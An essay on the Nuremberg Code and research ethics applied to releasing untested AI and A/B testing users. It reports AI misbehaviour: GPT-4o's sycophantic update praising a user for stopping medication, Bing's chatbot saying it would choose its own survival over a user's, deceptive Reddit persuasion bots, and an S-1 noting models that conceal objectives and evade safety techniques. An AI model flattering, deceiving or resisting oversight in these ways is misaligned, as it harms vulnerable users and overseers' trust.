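# The Nuremberg Code and the Release of Untested AI as Experimentation Without Consent

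## The Nuremberg Code and the rules that followed it

The Nuremberg Code is a list of ten conditions for permissible experiments on human beings. Three American judges wrote it into their verdict on a group of Nazi doctors in August 1947. The first and best-known condition is that the subject must consent. Later rules on human research draw heavily on the Code, including the Declaration of Helsinki and the US regulations under which a committee must approve a study before it starts. Critics of artificial intelligence (AI) companies now apply the Code to a practice the judges could not have had in mind, releasing AI systems to outsiders before anyone knows well what the systems will do. These critics argue that the public has become the subject of an experiment it never agreed to join.

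### The Doctors' Trial

After the Allies jointly tried the leaders of the Nazi state, the United States held twelve more trials in Nuremberg on its own. The first opened on 9 December 1946 against 23 defendants, 20 of them physicians, who were charged with murder and torture in experiments on concentration-camp prisoners. Doctors had frozen prisoners to test ways of reviving them, exposed them to the air pressure of high altitudes, and infected them with malaria and typhus. According to Shuster's *Fifty Years Later* (1997), the judges convicted 16 defendants and sentenced seven of them to hang.

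The judges wrote a code of research ethics largely because of how the defence argued, since they did not need one to reach a murder verdict. Defence lawyers pointed out that American researchers had also used prisoners, in malaria studies at an Illinois penitentiary, and said their clients had followed common practice. The prosecution's first witness on medical ethics, the German psychiatrist Werner Leibbrand, hurt its case by agreeing that the American studies were wrong, since prisoners could not be volunteers. The prosecution now had to show where acceptable research ended. In June 1947 it called Andrew Ivy, a physiologist nominated by the American Medical Association. Ivy defended the malaria studies and read out a set of rules he had drafted for the association. Under cross-examination he admitted that no such rules had existed in print in America before December 1946, the month the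 trial opened, but said physicians had understood them as a matter of common practice.

Much of the Code comes from Ivy's rules. In the 1990s a US presidential committee, the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), compared the texts, and its *The American Expert, the American Medical Association, and the Nuremburg Medical Trial* traces five of the Code's ten points almost word for word to his rules. The judges were more emphatic about consent than Ivy had been, though, and Shuster notes that they added the subject's right to withdraw.

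### What the ten points require

The judges headed the passage "Permissible Medical Experiments" and began by accepting that some human experiments, within limits, fit the ethics of the medical profession. The text, which the British Medical Journal reprinted as *The Nuremberg Code* (1996), then opens its list with the widely quoted sentence "The voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential."

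The text after that sentence sets stricter requirements. The subject must have legal capacity, meaning that the law recognises the person as able to decide (a small child does not qualify). The subject must also be free to choose, without force, fraud, deceit, duress or "overreaching" (taking unfair advantage of a stronger position). The subject must also know and understand enough to make an enlightened decision. Before accepting consent, the experimenter has to explain the nature, duration and purpose of the experiment, how it will proceed, the possible effects on the subject's health or person, and all hazards "reasonably to be expected".

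The Code requires comprehension as well as disclosure, so handing someone a form they do not understand is not enough. The judges required disclosure only of the hazards one could reasonably expect, presumably because there would be little need for an experiment whose dangers were all known in advance. Later writers call the full set of requirements informed consent.

The first point ends by making everyone who initiates, directs or engages in an experiment personally responsible for the quality of the consent, and nobody can delegate that responsibility "with impunity". This leaves little room for the defence lawyers' argument that the state had ordered the camp experiments.

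Consent is necessary under the Code, but it is not sufficient. Six of the other points also matter for the argument about AI:

- The experiment must promise results for the good of society that no other method could provide (point 2).
- It must build on animal experiments and on existing knowledge of the problem (point 3).
- Nobody may run it with prior reason to believe that death or disabling injury will occur (point 5).
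- The risk must never exceed what the humanitarian importance of the problem justifies (point 6).
- The subject must be free to end it (point 9).
- The scientist in charge must be prepared to stop if continuing is likely to injure, disable or kill (point 10).

Some of the Code's drafting is loose. Its ban on experiments expected to cause death does not apply, "perhaps", when the physicians also serve as subjects. Ivy had in mind yellow fever research, in which experimenters had done so. Ghooi (2011), in *The Nuremberg Code*, objects that a researcher's willingness to risk his own life gives him no right to risk anyone else's, and compares the exception to letting a drunken pilot fly because he is on board too. He also notes that the scientist must only "be prepared" to stop, which is weaker than having to stop. The subject's right to leave is also narrower than most summaries suggest, because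 it applies only once he has reached a physical or mental state in which continuing seems impossible to him. Ivy had conceded on the stand that in some experiments a subject cannot really withdraw. A volunteer already infected with malaria, for example, cannot end the infection by leaving the experiment.

### Consent rules before 1947

Written rules on consent existed in Germany decades before the Nuremberg Code. In the 1890s Albert Neisser, a dermatologist in Breslau, injected young women with a syphilis serum without their knowledge. After a public outcry, the Prussian government issued a directive in December 1900 that barred non-therapeutic procedures on minors and on anyone who had not clearly consented after hearing of the possible harms. A worse scandal followed in 1930, when about 250 children in Lübeck were vaccinated against tuberculosis and 72 of them died. In *Bar jeder Moral*,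 the medical historian Eckart credits that disaster and the campaigning of Julius Moses, a physician and parliamentarian, with bringing about the national guidelines of 28 February 1931.

The guidelines, available in English as *German Guidelines on Human Experimentation*, covered two activities. "Innovative therapy" aimed to help the patient, while "scientific experimentation" served research with no therapeutic purpose for that person. By definition, existing experience was not enough to judge the effects of either. Innovative therapy required the patient's consent after relevant information, except in an emergency where the doctor could not obtain it in time. Scientific experimentation required such consent without exception. The ministry also prohibited experiments that involved dying people or endangered children, and it condemned exploiting social hardship to carry out untried treatments.

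ACHRE thought the 1931 German rules more comprehensive and sophisticated than the Code. Its *Nuremburg and Research with Patients* says that Ivy brought them up twice in his testimony and that the prosecutor did not pursue the subject. Ghooi accuses the Code's authors of plagiarism, arguing that six of its ten points derive from the 1931 text. The resemblance is real, but the charge looks weak, because Ivy saw the German rules only after he had written his own report, which supplied much of the Code's wording. The German text also has no counterpart to the subject's freedom to leave the experiment or the experimenter's duty to be ready to stop it.

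The guidelines formally remained in force throughout the Nazi years but protected nobody in the camps. Even before 1933 they had little effect, in Eckart's account, because they were too abstract for daily research and no institution checked compliance. The Code was similarly abstract and also had no institution to check compliance.

### The Code's standing

Shuster reports that no country has adopted the whole Code as law and no major medical association has adopted it as its ethics. The judges created no body to enforce it. George Annas, a health lawyer who has written on the Code for decades, still considers physician researchers legally as well as ethically obliged to follow it (Annas (2024), in *The Nuremberg Code isn't just for prosecuting Nazis*). American courts have given that view limited support. Moreno (1997), in *Reassessing the Influence of the Nuremberg Code on American Medical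 Ethics*, found that a US court first cited the Code in 1973. By the time he wrote, the Supreme Court had discussed it only in dissent, in the 1987 case of an army sergeant who tried to sue over drug experiments the military had performed on him.

Many physicians thought the Code had nothing to do with them, because the Nazi doctors' conduct was so extreme and the camps were so unlike any hospital. They trusted the Hippocratic tradition to keep their own research ethical. They also had a serious practical objection: if voluntary consent is absolutely essential, research on small children is impossible, including tests of childhood vaccines. Annas adds that some disliked the Code because judges, not doctors, had written it. The psychiatrist and law professor Jay Katz summed up the prevailing attitude as "a good code for barbarians", but he did not share it. *The Nuremberg Code and the Nuremberg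 Trial* (1996), his rereading of the judgment, argues that the judges never meant to exempt the research that medical institutions customarily conduct.

The Pentagon took the Code more seriously than hospitals did, at least on paper. In 1952 a Defense Department lawyer, Stephen Jackson, concluded that the department had to use all of the Code's principles because they already had international legal sanction. The department adopted them in 1953 for research on defence against atomic, biological and chemical weapons, as Moreno found in recently declassified files. In practice, researchers did not always follow the Code. Eckart writes that between 1946 and 1956, researchers from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology encouraged schoolboys to join a science club and then fed them breakfast cereal containing radioactive isotopes.

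### From the Code to ethics boards

The Code's consent requirement became part of binding international law. Article 7 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty of 1966, forbids subjecting anyone "without his free consent to medical or scientific experimentation". The words "or scientific" extend the ban beyond medicine. The drafters rejected a proposed exception for measures in the interest of community health because they feared it would be abused. The research-ethics article *Back to WHAT?* explains that states may not suspend Article 7 even in a public emergency. But the Covenant binds the states that have ratified it, and it applies to private companies only through the laws those states make and enforce.

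In 1964 the World Medical Association, an international federation of doctors' organisations, adopted its own rules, the Declaration of Helsinki, which were less strict with doctors than the Code. MIT Technology Review's *The Dilemmas of Experimenting on People* (1997) describes how the original version let a doctor skip consent for an experimental treatment if asking was not "consistent with patient psychology", for instance because the truth might depress a dying patient. The association has revised the text many times, most recently in October 2024. Earlier versions addressed physicians, but the new one calls on everyone involved in medical research, including teams and organisations, to uphold its principles. It also asks researchers to consider how benefits, risks and burdens are distributed and calls for engagement with the communities concerned, according to the World Medical Association's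 *Revised Declaration of Helsinki adopted by the global medical community* (2024). The declaration remains a professional standard for medical research and does not have the force of law by itself.

In the United States, a scandal did more to shape the rules for research than either document. From 1932 to 1972, doctors of the US Public Health Service observed about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama. They did not tell the men what disease they had, and they withheld treatment even after penicillin had made it far more effective. A journalist exposed the study in 1972, and two years later Congress set up a national commission on research ethics. The commission's Belmont Report, published in 1979, rests on three principles. Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves and protecting those who cannot; informed consent follows from it. Beneficence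 means minimizing harms and maximizing benefits, which requires researchers to weigh the risks against the benefits. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research, as poor Black men did at Tuskegee, and who gains from it.

These principles shaped the federal regulations of 1981. Other federal agencies adopted most of those regulations in 1991, which is why they are called the Common Rule. The rule requires informed consent, with some exceptions, and prior approval by an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that includes at least one member from outside the institution. The surgeon general had already required committee review at institutions with Public Health Service grants in 1966. Neither the German guidelines nor the Code had made anyone responsible for reviewing a study beforehand and rejecting it if necessary.

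An ethics board has that power only where a rule or policy grants it. The Common Rule covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund, and it defines research narrowly, as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. The Food and Drug Administration imposes similar requirements on trials of drugs and medical devices, whoever funds them. A software company that spends its own money and does not make drugs or medical devices is mostly outside the US rules, so it can try a new product on millions of people without asking an ethics board.

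### The argument against AI companies

The critics therefore make a mainly moral case, which a company cannot answer by showing that it broke no regulation. They read the Code as a statement of what experimenters owe the people who bear the risk, and they see no reason why this obligation should bind doctors but not companies.

Annas firmly supports the Code, but he does not expect it to protect the public from every field of research that could endanger all humans. He names AI as one such field, alongside climate engineering and research that makes viruses more dangerous. For research that threatens the whole species, he wants multinational, democratic debate and approval.

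Critics who do rely on the Code have two practices in view. One is release itself. The other is the A/B test, in which a company shows different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares what they do. Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. Releasing an untested AI system, or varying it among users, is an experiment on human beings.
2. Such experiments need the subjects' informed consent.
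3. The public has not given it.

Therefore the release is wrong.

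## When testing on users is research on human subjects

Software companies constantly run A/B tests, most of them trivial. In US law, whether any of them is research on human subjects depends on the Common Rule, which counts an investigation as research only if it aims at generalizable knowledge. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines a human subject as a living person about whom an investigator obtains information by intervening or interacting, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses. Manipulating someone's environment counts as an intervention if the investigator does it for research purposes. A news feed or a chatbot's manner is presumably part of a user's environment, so an A/B test easily meets most of these criteria, but it is harder to establish that its purpose is research.

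### Why purpose decides

The emphasis on purpose goes back to *The Belmont Report*, which had to separate research from ordinary medical care. It defines practice as interventions "designed solely to enhance the well-being of an individual patient or client" that have a reasonable expectation of success. Research tests a hypothesis in order to draw general conclusions. The distinction does not depend on risk, so a dangerous operation is practice if the surgeon performs it for the patient's sake, and a harmless questionnaire can be research.

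The commission wrote that a procedure can be "experimental", in the sense of new or untested, without being research. But it added that radically new procedures should undergo formal research at an early stage to find out whether they are safe and effective. This helps the critics of AI companies, because it makes novelty a reason to start a formal study, with the protections that come with one.

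*The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics* (Beauchamp and Saghai, 2012) describes the Belmont Report's distinction as a segregation model, in which research and practice exclude each other. A commercial A/B test fits neither category well. A company that varies a chatbot to sell more subscriptions is not acting solely for each user's well-being, so the test is not practice in Belmont's sense. If the company is not seeking generalizable knowledge, the test is not research either. Doctors whose work falls outside the research rules still owe their patients the ordinary duties of medicine, but a product team has no comparable professional code.

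The same test can count as research or not depending on its purpose, even though the risk to users is the same. Suppose a team makes a chatbot warmer for 10,000 randomly chosen users and measures how lonely they are a month later. The team is doing research if it wants to learn how warm chatbots affect lonely people, perhaps for a journal article, but it is improving a product if it wants to increase sales.

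"Journal or sales" only roughly describes the legal line. In guidance on quality improvement in health care, HHS explains that an intention to publish does not by itself make a project research, and that a project can be research even if nobody plans to publish it. A clinic that introduces an untested treatment both to improve care and to establish scientifically whether it works may be doing research under the rules. Many technology companies are in a similar position. *Recovering the History of Informed Consent* (Sedenberg and Hoffmann, 2016) describes industry data science as moving from questions about one product towards general findings about human behaviour. Even so, the federal rules generally do not apply to such work if the company funds it.

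### Four disputed tests

Facebook's emotional contagion study is the best-known example. For one week in January 2012, the company altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether emotions spread between people online. *Ethical principles for trial design* reprints the sociologist Matthew Salganik's description of the method. One group saw fewer posts with positive words and another saw fewer with negative words, and each had its own control group. People who saw fewer positive posts then wrote slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, and the opposite happened in the other group. The effects were tiny, about one emotional word in a thousand according to Adam Kramer, the Facebook researcher who led the study.

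Facebook neither asked these users beforehand nor told them afterwards. *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) treated acceptance of the site's data policy as informed consent. Two of the three researchers had done the work while at Cornell University, but Cornell's ethics board decided it did not need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment and the university's researchers had seen only results. Sedenberg and Hoffmann call this a known loophole, in which a company collects the data without its academic partners and nobody has to seek approval. After a public outcry, the journal, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, published an expression of concern. Its editor acknowledged that Facebook did not have to follow the Common Rule but worried that the data collection had not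 been fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out.

The legal scholar James Grimmelmann thought Facebook did have such an obligation, under state law. A 2002 Maryland law requires anyone who conducts research on human subjects to follow the federal rules, whoever pays for it, and the Common Rule expressly leaves more protective state laws in force. In 2014, Grimmelmann and his colleague Leslie Meltzer Henry argued that Facebook had broken the Maryland law, as had the dating site OkCupid by telling some badly matched users that they were good matches. They asked the state's attorney general to act, but no public enforcement followed. Under their reading, privately funded research would lose its exemption, but product improvement probably would not, since the Maryland law presumably adopts the federal definition of research along with the federal rules.

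Koko, a non-profit online mental-health service whose users send each other short messages of support, tried a language model on people in distress. In January 2023 its co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that Koko had supported about 4,000 people with the help of GPT-3, an OpenAI model. GPT-3 drafted replies, which volunteers could edit or send. Recipients rated the AI-assisted messages higher than those people had written alone, and response times fell by half. But Morris reported that the messages stopped working once people learned a machine had helped to write them, and Koko withdrew the feature.

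Many readers took this to mean that Koko had deceived its users. Morris replied that the volunteers had chosen to use the tool and that the messages carried a note saying a bot had collaborated on them. He also maintained that the work was exempt from consent rules. The note gave users some disclosure, but much less than asking a distressed person to join a test would have. Koko's purpose is also hard to classify, because the trial looked like product development, but Morris publicly drew general lessons from it about simulated empathy, which is close to what the Common Rule means by generalizable knowledge.

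The purpose was much clearer at the University of Zurich, where researchers wanted to know how well AI could persuade people who did not know they were talking to it. Over four months in 2024 and 2025, they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Some accounts posed as a male rape survivor or a trauma counsellor, among others. For one group of posts, a second model guessed the author's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from past comments so that the reply could exploit those traits. The researchers' draft reported that the AI comments persuaded people three to six times as often as human comments did.

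The forum's moderators disclosed the experiment in April 2025, after the researchers had told them about it. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and nobody there had consented. A university ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to respect the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. According to the moderators, the team also switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again. Reddit threatened legal action, the university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

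Improve the News' *Reddit Threatens Legal Action Over Secret AI Bot Experiment* gives two reasons for the covert design: people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them, and earlier studies had relied on paid participants in artificial settings. These reasons have some merit, since ethics boards do sometimes approve research without consent, as when economists send employers fictitious CVs to measure racial discrimination. Telling the employers would ruin such a study, and the deception does them little harm. It is much harder to say that the Reddit experiment did little harm to strangers who confided in an invented rape survivor. The need for secrecy also does not explain why the bots had to claim such histories.

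OpenAI's update of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, had no academic purpose. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened in unusual detail. Before the launch, the company ran its standard evaluations and then an A/B test on a small number of users, tracking thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use. The users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them too readily) and decided to launch it.

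OpenAI began rolling out the update to all users on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By that Sunday, the company could see that the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025) reports that when one user said he was going to stop taking his medication, ChatGPT told him it was proud of him. Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying".

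Hill and Valentino-DeVries later investigated for the New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). According to a summary by the technology site The Decoder, the flattering version won its A/B tests because users came back more often, and managers overruled a warning from the team responsible for the model's tone. The newspaper found nearly 50 people who had suffered mental-health crises while talking to ChatGPT, nine of whom went to hospital and three of whom died. These figures cover ChatGPT use more broadly and do not measure the effect of the April update, since one of the dead, the teenager Adam Raine, died about two weeks before it.

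Later disputes have mostly concerned money and reliability. In 2026 Anthropic removed its coding tool, Claude Code, from the features listed for its cheaper Pro plan. The Decoder quotes an Anthropic manager who called this a "small test on ~2% of new prosumer signups" and said existing subscribers were unaffected. The software developer Simon Willison doubted the figure, since everyone he had talked to was seeing the new price list. Some programmers also object to companies quietly varying how coding tools work, because a firm that measures whether a tool helps its staff cannot tell if a bad result came from the tool or from the test group its staff were put in. These complaints are reasonable, but the harms involved are far less serious than those research ethics was developed to prevent.

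### Asking first

OpenAI has taken part in a study that shows companies can ask users for consent, though companies sometimes say this is impractical. In March 2025, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI reported a randomized trial of whether chatbots make people lonelier. Hill and Valentino-DeVries trace OpenAI's first study of how its chatbot affected users to the voice feature it introduced in May 2024.

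The trial's 981 participants agreed to take part, and an ethics board approved the plan. The researchers randomly assigned them to use a chatbot through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations with it for four weeks. Voice seemed to reduce loneliness at first compared with text, but the advantage faded at high levels of use. People who used the chatbot most were lonelier and more dependent on it. This finding is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk and lonely people may talk more.

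The study examined how a chatbot's manner affects the people who use it, much the same question that OpenAI's product tests had missed. Requiring consent does limit what a study can show, because volunteers differ from ordinary users and people who know they are in a study may behave differently. A test of 981 people could also miss a harm that affects one user in 100,000. But after the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI planned to add an opt-in "alpha" phase before some launches, so it evidently thought it could learn something useful from volunteers.

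Academic researchers do not always ask for consent either, or at least do not always report it. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, used a language model to check papers from two large AI conferences, NeurIPS and AAAI. Of the papers that collected data from people, only 17.5% reported obtaining consent and 25.8% reported independent ethical review. Some of the others may have done both without mentioning it.

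### The A/B illusion

The bioethicist and lawyer Michelle Meyer makes the main defence of testing on users. A company that introduces an untested practice for all its users usually attracts little criticism. If it instead gives half of them one practice and half another to compare the results, people accuse it of treating users as guinea pigs. Meyer calls this the A/B illusion, because the critics focus on the experiment and overlook the untested practice that users would otherwise live under.

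Facebook already chose which posts people saw before it ran its study. Some people worried that friends' cheerful posts made users envious, others worried that gloomy posts made them sad, and nobody knew who was right. Meyer argued that users were exposed to one possible harm or the other whatever Facebook did, and that the experiment at least offered a way to find out which. She also argued that an ethics board could lawfully have approved the study without consent. The federal rules let a board waive consent if the risk is minimal, the waiver does not harm people's rights or welfare, and the study could not practicably be done without the waiver. The board can also require the researchers to inform people afterwards, which Facebook did not do.

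Meyer and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to Experiments That Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, tested whether people reason this way. They ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants, using scenarios from health care, vehicle design, global poverty and other fields. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety precautions and can print them on the doctors' badges or on posters. Some participants judged a decision to use one method everywhere, and others judged an experiment comparing the two. Participants often rated the experiment as inappropriate even when they were content with either policy for everyone. More education and greater scientific literacy made no difference.

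Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn came to the opposite conclusion in *Critical Condition* (2020), based on six studies of corporate experiments. Participants accepted an experiment when they accepted every policy in it, even if it involved deception or lacked consent. When they objected to one of the policies, they disliked the experiment no more than they disliked that policy. The researchers also pointed out that comparing averages can mislead. Suppose half of a group scores policy A at 5 and policy B at 2, while the other half does the reverse. Each policy averages 3.5. If everyone gives the experiment the score of the policy they like less, it averages 2. The experiment then looks less popular than both policies, although nobody scored it below the policy they like less.

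Asking the same people about both policies and the experiment comparing them can avoid the trap. Meyer's group did this in five further studies with 1,955 participants (Heck et al., 2020) and found that people often objected to an experiment while approving of both policies in it. Mazar, Elbaek and Mitkidis replied with *Experiment Aversion Does Not Appear to Generalize* (2023). The illusion is probably real for some people in some settings, but how common it is remains unsettled. Opinion surveys cannot determine what companies may do to their users, and Meyer's underlying point does not depend on them. If two policies are each acceptable for everyone, it is hard to see why comparing them should be wrong.

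That defence assumes that both versions are acceptable and that nobody is deceived in a way they would object to. It works well for badges and posters, but not for the Zurich bots, because a policy of sending fake abuse survivors to argue with everyone on the forum would have been worse than the experiment. Facebook's case is less clear. Few people would want the company to hide their friends' happy news as a general policy, but it was already filtering posts for its own reasons.

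Meyer's argument also assumes that the company will learn something relevant from the test. OpenAI's A/B test measured whether people liked the new GPT-4o and used it. An excessively flattering chatbot can do well on both measures, and the results gave the company confidence in a version it should have held back.

Meyer argues that comparing two untested versions is no worse than imposing one of them on everybody. By the same reasoning, an untested general release is no better than an A/B test. A company cannot use this argument to excuse its A/B tests and then treat an untested release as beyond criticism because it had no control group. OpenAI's test reached a small number of users, while the launch was in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

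### Purpose or harm

An alternative to the legal test is to ask how a change might harm people, regardless of what the company hopes to learn. The Common Rule's definition of minimal risk could serve as the threshold. Under that definition, harm or discomfort must be no more likely or severe than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or routine examinations. Boards now apply this threshold only to projects that count as research, but a harm test would apply it to all projects.

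A psychologist who tests red buttons against green ones to learn how colour affects choice is doing research, but a shop that runs the same test to sell more shoes is not. Under the harm test, both can go ahead without special consent, which seems right. Asking people to read a consent form about a button would waste their time and teach them to click through the next form.

The two tests give the opposite results for a more agreeable chatbot. If the aim is to keep users coming back, the purpose test does not restrict the change. The harm test requires careful study first, probably with volunteers, because a model that praises whatever users say will eventually praise someone for stopping necessary medicine. OpenAI had discussed the risks of sycophancy before the update, so it could have foreseen the kind of harm, if not its extent. Most users would suffer nothing worse than irritation, so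 a test based on average risk would pass the update. A useful harm test therefore has to consider the users most likely to be hurt.

The bot posing as a trauma survivor is research when a university runs it to study persuasion. The purpose test does not cover the same bot when a marketing firm runs it to sell a product. The harm test covers both uses but may not rule out either, since many people who argued with the Zurich bots probably came away with nothing worse than a changed opinion. They still had reason to object, because someone had won their trust with a false story and used that trust to try to change their beliefs. A harm test limited to injury and distress would therefore need a separate rule against deceiving people about who or what is talking to them.

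## Whether releasing an AI model is an experiment

An A/B test resembles an experiment because it has random groups and a measured outcome. A general release usually has neither, but critics still call it an experiment, and most of them mean the word literally.

### The critics' case

In February 2023 Microsoft put a chatbot into its Bing search engine, and within two weeks more than a million people in 169 countries had access to it. The bot told one user that it would probably choose its own survival over the user's. Microsoft limited conversations to six questions and continued to add the bot to Skype and its mobile apps. In *For Chat-Based AI, We Are All Once Again Tech Companies’ Guinea Pigs*, the technology columnist Mims (2023) called the launch a massive experiment with the public as test subjects.

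Much of his evidence came from the companies' statements. Sam Altman had written on Twitter that OpenAI thought it critical to show people its tools early, "while still somewhat broken", to get enough input to fix them. Sarah Bird, who worked on responsible AI at Microsoft, said the company was almost uniquely able to collect user feedback at a global scale. Google gave a similar reason for the upcoming release of its chatbot, Bard.

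Celeste Kidd, a psychologist at Berkeley, told Mims that this was like putting a possible carcinogen into drinking water to see whether it causes cancer. "After, you can't take it back," she said. Her research suggests that people learning about something new quickly form a lasting opinion, so a confident falsehood at that stage can do lasting damage. The comparison understates how much choice early users had, since they sought out the new Bing, whereas people can't easily avoid tap water. It fits bystanders better, such as someone who reads a false article without knowing a chatbot wrote it.

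Linnet Taylor, a professor of data governance, invokes the Nuremberg Code in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology. She argues that companies had made mass testing normal before chatbots. They tried out biometric and payment systems in refugee camps and gave families free housing in return for living in a permanent marketing experiment. Software firms also came to treat their products as a "continual beta", never finished and always under observation. Taylor considers generative AI the extreme case. Its early results included students cheating in exams and lawyers filing briefs that cited invented cases. She objects that regulation makes individuals responsible for their own safety when they are the subjects of the experiment.

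Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the founders of modern AI, said in Berlin on 6 November 2026 that "we are all guinea pigs in an enormous experiment" run by about a dozen people. According to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI* (2026), he contrasted AI companies, which largely assess their own systems, with aviation, construction and pharmaceutical firms, which have to satisfy independent evaluators. Three days later, Barnes (2026) applied the idea to a single company in *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, while granting that the company had tried to keep its products safe.

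The prospectus Anthropic had just filed for its first public sale of shares lists risks that support the critics' case. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335. In them, Anthropic says that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". It also reports that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its ability to measure alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend, "may decline as a result".

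Companies must disclose risks to investors and have good legal reasons to list every danger they can think of, so these passages are not forecasts. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company played the danger down, mentioning existential risk only briefly to sound like a normal business. Either way, Anthropic has told investors that it may become unable to judge what it sells. An investment strategist quoted by Ortutay praises such disclosure because it lets people understand the risks before they decide whether to take part. This is close to informed consent, though the disclosure is meant for people who buy the shares.

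### Technology as a social experiment

The idea that new technology is an experiment on society predates the dispute about chatbots. Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger described engineering as social experimentation in their 1983 textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, and they proposed informed consent as the main test of whether such an experiment is acceptable. Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer later wrote of society as a laboratory, pointing out that some risks of a new technology are unpredictable, so people discover them only by using it in the real world.

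*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) builds on both. Van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience operating it to readily judge its social benefits and risks from that experience. A technology can meet this definition even if nobody intends to learn anything.

Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a built-in camera and a small display, was experimental because nobody knew how people would behave once anyone nearby might be filming them. A new bridge of a known design is not experimental, because engineers have seen many like it stand or fall. Van de Poel admits that the distinction is hard to draw, and that a technology can be experimental in one respect but not in another. Nuclear power, for example, has more than fifty years of operating experience, but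 that is very little for judging how to store waste safely for 10,000 years.

A new frontier model is also partly familiar and partly untested. People have used chatbots for years, so everyone should know by now that they sometimes invent facts. There is much less experience with AI agents, which carry out long series of actions on their own. Experience with one model may also be a poor guide to the next. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio argues that training by trial and error produces systems that search for whatever actions best achieve the goals their training rewarded. A more capable system searches better, so misbehaviour could become more severe as models improve. He presents this as a hypothesis. If he is right, a new model differs from the last one more than people would expect from its version number.

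Van de Poel's definition matters because of the control dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, its makers can change it easily but do not know what it will do to society. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is hard. Van de Poel doubts that better forecasting can solve this. He would rather introduce technologies gradually, watch their effects and keep the ability to stop.

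### No hypothesis and no control group

Scientists usually use "experiment" in a narrower sense. They state a hypothesis, write a protocol, compare groups and stop when they have an answer. A company that releases a model may do none of this.

In Van de Poel's account, people learn from a new technology by trial and error, and often there is no single experimenter, because engineers, companies and governments all help introduce it. He calls this a de facto experiment and wants to make it a deliberate one, under sixteen conditions adapted largely from research ethics.

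Defenders of the companies can still object that critics use "experiment" in two senses. Critics call a release an experiment because it exposes people to effects nobody can foresee, but they rely on consent rules that judges and regulators wrote for designed studies. Their conclusion that a release needs consent follows only if the reason for requiring consent in a study also applies to a release.

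Part of that reason applies to a launch. As in a study, people bear a poorly understood risk, and whoever decides to go ahead has interests of their own. The lack of a protocol doesn't reduce the risk, but it makes it less likely that anyone will learn from the harm. However, consent in medicine also protects people's control over their own bodies, which a chatbot launch does not threaten in the way an injection does. I therefore think "experiment" is a fair description of a frontier release, but most of the moral argument still has to be made.

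### Use or knowledge

In 2023, Altman and Bird offered learning as a reason to release models early, though a company may answer that it releases a model for people to use and that anything it learns is a by-product. What the companies learn is also worth money. Mims describes companies passing users' prompts and the model's answers to paid trainers, whose corrections improve the next version. Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, told him that firms without such data might have to spend millions of dollars on a poorer substitute.

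Tesla has long defended its driver-assistance software in the same way, saying it needs data from customers' cars to make the software as good as a human driver. A release can serve both purposes, as an untested treatment in a clinic can.

Lambert accepted that the public were guinea pigs and still thought the experiment could go ahead. He expected a lot of harm from this kind of AI and thought it better for people to know it was coming. He also preferred that Microsoft run the experiment rather than a start-up, because Microsoft would at least fix problems once the press coverage got bad enough. His defence is more candid than denying that there is an experiment, but it relies on the harm being visible and repairable, which Kidd disputes.

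### Every new product

If uncertainty about social effects is enough to make a release an experiment, many products are experiments. Philosophical Disquisitions' *New Technologies as Social Experiments* (2016) uses the iPhone as its example. Nobody knew in 2007 how smartphones would affect privacy or attention, yet Apple could launch one without the decade or so of trials that a new cancer drug would have needed. The post describes this lax treatment of phones as odd. A defender of the companies could argue instead that a definition is too broad to be useful if it means Apple experimented on humanity.

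Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at Georgia Tech, conceded to Mims that every new product is in some sense an experiment. But he complained that drugs, vehicles and even advertising have to meet standards before they reach the public, while AI had none. This is no longer true everywhere, as the European Union has since passed an AI Act. His reply does not depend on AI being unique, because he asks only that it get the kind of scrutiny other risky products get.

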